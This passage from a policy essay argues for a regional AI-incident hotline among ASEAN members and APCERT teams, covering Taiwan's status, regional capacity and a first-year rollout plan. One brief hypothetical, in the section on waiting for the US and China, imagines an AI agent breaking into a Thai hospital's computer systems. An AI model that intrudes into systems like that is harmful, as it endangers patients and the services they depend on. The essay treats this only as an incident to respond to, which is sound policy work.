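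The AHA Centre shows that ASEAN governments will accept a regional emergency office. In May 2026 their leaders asked officials to develop its response system further. In their summit statement, they favoured science-based triggers, standby arrangements and emergency funds that members can access quickly (ASEAN, 2026). These would suit AI incidents too, although reporting one may require a government to admit fault, which reporting a typhoon does not.

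For a start in 2027, the ASEAN Regional CERT looks like the best host for the directory, with APCERT as the link to the rest of Asia. The drawback is that the two organisations would have to cooperate, but neither can do the job alone, mostly because of their memberships.

### Can China and Taiwan belong to the same network?

Taiwan's teams could not join an ASEAN network as full members, because ASEAN's members are states and none of them recognises Taiwan as one. The network might still work with a Taiwanese university or company.

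APCERT's founders avoided this problem by making teams the members. Their proposal, still on an old APCERT conference site, opened the group to "all suitably qualified" response teams in the region. Two Taiwanese teams, TWCERT/CC and TWNCERT, became full members alongside CNCERT/CC, the mainland team that helped found the network. The names are a compromise, since both Taiwanese teams have "Taiwan" in their titles, while APCERT's lists have given their economy as "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses at the Olympics. Cybil Portal's *Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT)*, a page in a directory of cyber aid projects, lists China and Taiwan among 22 countries.

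APCERT held its 2024 annual meeting in Taipei, with TWCERT/CC as co-host (TWCERT/CC's *2024 APCERT AGM & Conference in Taipei Strengthens Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2024)). It is unclear whether mainland China's team attended, but teams from both the mainland and Taiwan took part in the August 2026 drill. India and Pakistan are another difficult pair. Pakistan's national team joined only nine months after the two countries had fought, and India is also on the Cybil list.

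This is some of the best evidence for Tang's claim, because the members of APCERT do not share an alliance or a view of Taiwan's status. But it does not show that the mainland and Taiwanese teams would warn each other, since a team can work through a drill with two dozen others without speaking to the one across the strait. Beijing has tolerated this arrangement but might not tolerate a more prominent one.

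Taiwan remains in APCERT under the name "Chinese Taipei", but the same name did not protect its observer seat at the WHO's annual assembly. Taiwan attended from 2009 to 2016, and the invitations stopped in 2017, after voters had elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. Taiwan may have lost the seat partly because the WHO had to invite it again every year, so Beijing only had to block the next invitation. A team in APCERT stays a member unless the others remove it. An AI network should copy that rule and avoid any seat that needs yearly renewal.

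Taiwan could still send messages to the WHO while excluded from its assembly. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO about at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan. The agency said that the patients had been isolated and asked for more information. Taiwan later called the email a warning, arguing that health professionals would infer from the isolation that the disease might spread between people. The WHO answered that the email had not mentioned such spread. The text, which Taiwan published in April 2020, confirms that it did not, but Taiwan's interpretation is also reasonable.

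Taiwan's email to the WHO probably made little difference to the pandemic, since the WHO learned of the outbreak from other sources the same day. But the dispute over it suggests what a hotline's message form should include. A line such as "Spread between people: seen, suspected or unknown" would have forced Taiwan to state its suspicion openly. Taiwan also complained that it never received a useful answer, which is easy to prove when a message asks for a reply by a set hour.

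If Taiwan can't join the ASEAN directory, it could still receive warnings through APCERT. All of ASEAN's eleven members except Cambodia and Timor-Leste are on the Cybil list, and any of those nine could forward a warning if its sender had labelled it for the wider community. ASEAN's strategy already encourages exchanges between its Regional CERT and response teams in other regions. Taiwan would get warnings a little late and depend on a neighbour's goodwill, which is worse than membership but better than what it has with the WHO.

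How governments launch the network may also matter. Beijing would have less to object to if APCERT's members quietly agreed to take calls about AI than if ministers publicly signed a declaration. Tang, as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, may therefore be an awkward sponsor.

### What Southeast Asia can already do

*AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), from AI Safety Asia and the Brookings Institution, is the broadest study of the region's readiness. It reviewed AI policy in Southeast Asia's eleven countries and drew some of its recommendations from six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society. It found that policy was more mature in some countries than in others, and that the region had persistent gaps, including in national plans for managing AI risks. It recommends that ASEAN reduce the differences between national approaches and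 cooperate more on training, research and risk management over the next five years.

This method is good for finding out which policies exist and what informed people think is missing, but it can't show whether a duty team could make sense of a misbehaving model at night. AI Safety Asia, which organised the roundtables and employed two of the three authors, also campaigns for regional cooperation, so its preference for more cooperation is unsurprising. The finding that capacity is uneven is easier to trust because ASEAN's own figures support it.

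ASEAN's strategy lists national rules for protecting critical infrastructure. Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam have them in force. Cambodia and Laos have drafts, the Philippines has a bill before its congress, and the list has no entry for Myanmar or Timor-Leste. In a country without such rules, the contact point may receive a good warning but have no power to make an electricity company search its logs.

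Training is further along. By July 2025 a Japanese-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials, and one in Singapore had trained 2,033 senior officials in 69 programmes. Most of the courses were in cybersecurity, however, and the strategy lists a shortage of people who understand AI security as a problem. Singapore is the only ASEAN member in the international network of AI evaluators, so for the first few years other ASEAN countries would rely heavily on its judgement about what a model had done.

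Outside powers are offering help. On 17 November Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership to look for ways to deal with new vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). A day earlier Malaysia had called for closer cooperation with China on AI rules and safeguards (The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026)). An analysis for Australia's Lowy Institute recommends "multialignment", or working with many partners at once, in crisis management. This would be fine for a hotline as long as the partners only teach courses and have no role in the duty room.

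### Should the region wait for the two powers?

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have most of the developers of the most advanced models. If an agent breaks into a Thai hospital's computer systems, the company that holds the agent's logs and can cut off its account is probably in California or Hangzhou. A regional network can tell Thailand's neighbours how to recognise the agent, but it can't cut off the account.

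That is a serious limit, but a joint office could reduce it. If eleven governments each wanted an emergency contact at the same ten developers, they would need 110 arrangements. A joint office would need 21, ten with developers and eleven with member governments. A developer that might ignore Timor-Leste would also find it harder to ignore an office representing about 700 million people. Members could still call developers directly if the office was out of service.

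The region also has problems that neither superpower will solve for it. Victims of scams in Singapore lost more than S$385 million in the first half of 2024, and Thais lost 79.5 billion baht to online fraud between 2022 and 2024, according to ASEAN's strategy. Those figures cover all online scams, including many that used no AI, so they are better evidence of criminals who target several countries than of AI incidents. But scammers who fool a bank customer in Bangkok with a cloned voice will soon try the same trick in Kuala Lumpur, and a same-day description of it would help. In November the region's banking associations agreed to share more information on cybersecurity and to hold workshops on scams twice a year, according to *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026). A hotline would help with live frauds, for which a workshop every six months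 is too slow.

Shared infrastructure is another reason to build a regional network. ASEAN's members are connecting their electricity networks to trade power across borders, so a failure in one country's control systems could affect its neighbours. Small states have the most to gain, because they can't afford their own evaluators and nobody has promised to pass on what the United States and China tell each other.

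So waiting makes little sense. The US-China channel would help most with containing a model at its source, while a regional network would help most with protecting the places the model might reach next. ASEAN could connect the two through its Regional Forum, a security dialogue that includes the United States and China and has worked on its own directory of cyber contacts. That directory can include Washington but not Taipei, the reverse of APCERT's membership.

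### A first year

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and its prime minister has already proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, thinks countries with different rules can find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). ASEAN may still not take up a hotline, because Singapore's announced theme is economic integration and wider partnerships, and ASEAN's main AI project in 2026 was about helping small businesses.

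If the governments did want to begin in January, they could proceed in this order:

1. **Directory (January and February).** Each member names one office and a deputy, with a number that someone answers at night. The officers meet once in person to exchange signing keys.
2. **Test calls (March to May).** Every pair speaks once. With eleven members, five pairs can call each week while one country rests, so all 55 calls take 11 weeks.
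3. **Message template (June and July).** Officers try a short form on past incidents and agree on translations of the fixed terms. ASEAN's proposed reporting template could serve as the first draft.
4. **Drill (August or September).** One member warns all the others at night about an invented AI incident, on the lines of the substation exercise suggested earlier for two duty rooms.
5. **Review (October to December).** Members repeat the test calls, compare the results and decide whether to continue.

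The test calls come before the template because diplomats could easily spend a year on a form before discovering that nobody answers at the number they send it to. The first round may well be disappointing. In 2024, 56% of the Budapest Convention's contact points replied within an hour. At that rate, ASEAN's offices would answer about 31 of the 55 calls in that time.

The eleven ASEAN members need not all join at once. Singapore recently brought together 17 countries to protect undersea infrastructure, an example the Lowy Institute's analysis cites. Five willing ASEAN members could similarly start with the ten pairs they form, without consensus among the rest, and open the directory to others later. This would at first leave out some of the weakest countries, which most need the warnings, so the five should agree to send urgent notices to every member from the beginning.

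The members should decide in January what would count as success. A reasonable target might be for 50 of the 55 pairs to connect within an hour in the second round of calls. If far fewer do, the members should fix their night rosters before paying for a central desk.
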